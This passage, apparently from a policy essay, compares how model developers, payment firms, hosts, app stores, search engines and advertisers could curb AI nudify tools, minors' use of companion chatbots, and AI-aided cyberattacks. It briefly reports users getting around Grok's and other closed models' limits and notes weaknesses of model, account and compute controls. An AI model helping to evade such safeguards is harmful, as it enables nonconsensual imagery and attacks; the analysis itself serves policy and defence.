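American law reaches few of these. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only distribution. Its 48-hour removal rule, in effect since May 2026, helps victims who find and report an image, but other people may have copied it by then. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies. Tennessee's covers tools designed to make such images, while Arkansas's covers image generators that people have used to make them, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards.

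Minnesota's newer law goes further by barring anyone who controls a website, app or similar service from letting users nudify a picture. It took effect on August 1, 2026, and TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) puts the fines at $500,000. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused xAI's request in September to temporarily block the law. The blog Techdirt objects that the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person in the picture consented.

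### Safeguards in closed models

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. The developer processes every request, so it can refuse any of them, and a fix reaches every app that rents the model. This makes the developer the company in the chain best able to supervise how people use the model.

These safeguards sometimes fail, however. Ding and colleagues cite reports that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis, and that a chat group with thousands of members worked on getting around Grok's limits. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that makes fake nudes. Grok accounted for about 13% of the mentions of AI models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Filtering nude pictures out of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either, since researchers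 have found that models can still produce child abuse images afterwards.

Nobody seems to have studied which models the nudify apps run on. If most of them rent closed models, a handful of model developers could shut down much of the trade, but those developers can do little about apps that run open-weight models.

### Payment firms and model-sharing sites

Civitai, a website for sharing image models, hosted many that reproduce a particular person. In May 2025 it lost its card processor, so users could no longer buy the credits that pay for images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned models of real people the same month, citing pressure from payment firms and new laws. A similar site, Tensor.Art, later announced "temporary" restrictions for the same reason.

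Users responded by copying the models before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site. That may be a minority of such models, since Ding and colleagues cite an earlier count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" models on model-sharing sites. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in talk of models and tools on 4chan that July and August, which might be displacement. But their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they can't compare activity before and after it.

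Payment firms enforce rules both too strictly and too loosely. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, an official of an adult-industry trade group says nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey reported being banned by Stripe, a payment company. He complains that Stripe also profited from AI platforms that exploit performers' images. According to 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, payment firms have also pressured Itch.io, a games site.

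### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, had more than 650,000 users. It closed in early May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the site's notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), "a critical service provider" had left for good and the site had lost data. The provider's name and motives are unknown, so the provider's departure may not have been deliberate enforcement.

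Fontana and colleagues cited a study of three forums, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which tracked the sections for fakes on each forum. The researchers predicted each section's activity from the forum's other pornographic sections, then compared the prediction with actual activity over the next 23 weeks.

- On the first forum, users made 737 more posts a week than predicted.
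- On the second, posts tagged as AI-generated ran 103 a week above the prediction, but posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no reliable change.
- On 4chan's board for adult requests, the excess was about 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a fake.

Activity on these sites didn't fall, but the closure of MrDeepfakes probably didn't cause most of the rise. The site had collected 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, so its members could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on one forum unless the site had become much busier by the end. Posting on that forum also began to exceed the prediction in March, before the House vote and around the time a British deadline for online platforms took effect. Better tools and publicity may explain more of the rise. The study can't test the 48-hour removal rule because its data end in September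 2025.

Hosting is concentrated. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudify websites, in which Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 and Google's sign-in worked on 53. If these three companies refused such customers, most of the sites would have to rebuild part of their service, though other suppliers exist.

### Lawsuits and seized domains

Courts can act against the websites directly. In *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, the San Francisco City Attorney's Office announced that ten of the most-visited nudify sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. Indicator later counted two settlements and 11 sites shut down in the state in *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. People outside California may still be able to reach some of them.

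Other companies helped trace the sites' operators. Chiu, the city attorney, told ABC7 News (*SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*) that his office had contacted search and payment companies that the sites used. Helping to trace operators takes less work than judging content, and it carries less risk for innocent customers because a prosecutor still has to prove the case.

In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 websites under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites showed fake pornography of 1,200 people. The US Justice Department had seized similar domains in June. A seizure targets specific sites, but an operator may be able to reopen under a new address.

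### Advertising and search

Meta sued a nudify developer in June 2025 and promised to crack down on nudify adverts. Indicator still found more than 25,000 of them on Meta's platforms that year. Between April and June 2026, the Tech Transparency Project traced about 7,600 more to a single Chinese agency, one of the 11 official agents that sell Meta's advertising in China. Meta removed these only after users had seen them, according to Purnell. Meta earned $18.4 billion from China in 2024, so it has some reason to be lenient with the agents.

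Better advert checks would mostly hurt smaller nudify services, because the most popular ones get many customers through referrals from adult sites and content creators. Medeiros and colleagues found that two-thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned a nudify app had also posted a referral link, usually to earn credits. Mentions of one leading app fell sharply after it reserved the right to cancel those credits, though some users moved to other apps.

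Search engines also lead people to deepfake pornography. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When the search combined a name with "deepfake", 99.69% of the first pages included a deepfake pornography site. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from such results, and sent a similar letter to payment companies.

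### How the companies compare

Kraakman's first condition is about the wrongdoer, so whether it is met doesn't depend on the choice of gatekeeper. Nudify tools meet it, because many operators are abroad or hide their identities. Companion chatbots meet it only partly, because the law can act on the well-known companies directly. California's companion chatbot law, for example, lets injured people sue them. Gatekeepers are needed mainly for small or foreign apps.

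The table applies the other three conditions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Company | Own reason to act | Stops nudify tools? | Detects them cheaply? | Keeps minors off companions? | Detects minors cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer | Some | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Model-sharing site | Weak | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
| App developer | Varies | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
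| Advertising platform | Weak | Hardly | Mostly | Hardly | Partly |
| Search engine | Weak | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Hosting firm | Weak | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Payment processor | Some | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| App store | Some | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

Companies in the chain differ in how much reason they have to enforce AI rules. Model developers, payment firms and app stores have reputations to protect with ordinary customers. Advertising platforms earn money from adverts for apps that break the rules, and search engines, hosting firms and model-sharing sites lose little when a customer behaves badly. The developer of a nudify app profits from the abuse, while a company that offers AI companions may fear lawsuits from parents.

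**Stopping nudify tools.** No company can do this alone, because each leaves an alternative open:

- A closed-model developer controls only its own model.
- A model-sharing site can't recall copies.
- An app developer can add a filter, but users can switch apps.
- Payment firms don't touch free services.
- A hosting firm's customer can move.
- A search engine can hide a site only from people who don't know its address.
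- App stores don't control websites.

Advertising platforms rate lowest because the largest services can do without adverts.

**Detecting nudify tools.** Model and app developers process each picture, so an automatic check adds little cost. App stores can test image apps with artificial nudes. If a small newsroom can find thousands of nudify adverts from outside, advertising platforms should be able to find them too. A model-sharing site can spot a model named after an actress but can't tell how people will use a general-purpose model. Hosting and payment firms know who their customers are, but not what those customers' users upload. Search engines can recognise the search term "nudify" but not an innocent phrase that leads to the same tool.

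The developer of a companion app is best placed to keep minors off it, because it runs the accounts and conversations and can restrict minors without affecting adults. It has trouble establishing users' ages, however. An app store's age signal could help, but it doesn't cover people who use the companion's website. A model developer that rents its model to a companion company can end that company's access or look for signs in the text that a user is a child, but it usually doesn't hold the user's account.

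Other companies in the chain could do little to enforce AI rules. A hosting firm can only cut off a service for everyone, and a model-sharing site or search engine rarely knows who will use an AI companion. A bank card is some evidence that a user is an adult, but free chatbots don't require one. Advertising platforms often know users' stated ages and could stop showing minors adverts for AI companions, though minors could still hear about the services from friends. Indicator found more than 2,000 rule-breaking adverts for AI girlfriend services on Meta's platforms in 2025.

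### Cyberattacks and weapons

Some AI rules aim to prevent much larger harms, such as AI helping someone attack a hospital's network or make a biological weapon. For these, deterring casual users achieves little, because one capable group may be enough to cause a disaster. Punishment comes too late, and some attackers work for governments that protect them.

App stores can do little to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. A serious attacker is likely to work at a computer, through a website or direct access to a model, and the requests don't pass through the store. A phone filter that recognises nudity can't recognise a stage of a cyberattack. Removing a chatbot's phone app would mainly inconvenience its ordinary users.

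Three other controls act closer to the danger:

- **Models:** A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate checks on what goes in and out. It can also test a model before release and decide whether to publish its files. Once it publishes them, it can't enforce any of these limits on the copies.
- **Accounts:** One question about a software flaw is usually innocent, but a sequence of requests can reveal an attack in progress. A company that keeps track of accounts can spot the pattern, close the account and alert the victim. It can also require proof of identity for its most sensitive tools.
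- **Computing power:** The largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary computers, so most people who run one rent the hardware. A cloud company can check who is renting and how much. Governments can restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

Developers and cloud companies can at least see some of the relevant conduct, but their controls have weaknesses too. A developer that refuses every question about software flaws also blocks the people who fix them, so identity checks may work better than blanket refusals. Attackers can spread their work over several accounts. Limits on computing power don't affect small models that run on a laptop, and they weaken as small models become more capable.

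### Does pressure at several points add up?

Past bans often moved people elsewhere. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, and MrDeepfakes opened within about a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also point to two US laws from 2018 against online sex trafficking. Two large sex advert sites closed, but within months adverts and visits to offshore sites had risen.

Research on other Reddit bans suggests that they can harm the communities that receive the banned users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) found that bans cleaned up Reddit but made general-interest forums on Voat, a rival site, more toxic. It is harder to establish how many people moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) tracked talk about moving, but says this can't show whether any individual moved.

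Controls at different companies add up when a user has to pass all of them, but may not when the user can choose between them. Suppose people have to find a nudify service, open it and pay for it, and controls at each step stop 30% of those who get that far. Only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) end up with a picture. But if they can use an app, a website or a bot, closing two of the three may stop nobody who knows about the third.

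Search, hosting and payment controls complement an app store ban because they also affect the website users would turn to next. A second app store ban adds much less. The 4chan data suggest that the remaining obstacles would hinder people without technical skill. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image got a response that the researchers could detect, though others may have been answered privately.

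Mistakes add up in the same way. If five companies each wrongly turned away 2% of honest customers, and their mistakes were unrelated, nearly 10% of those customers would lose at least one service. Adult performers and artists who work with nudity would probably lose more, because the companies would tend to make mistakes about the same people.
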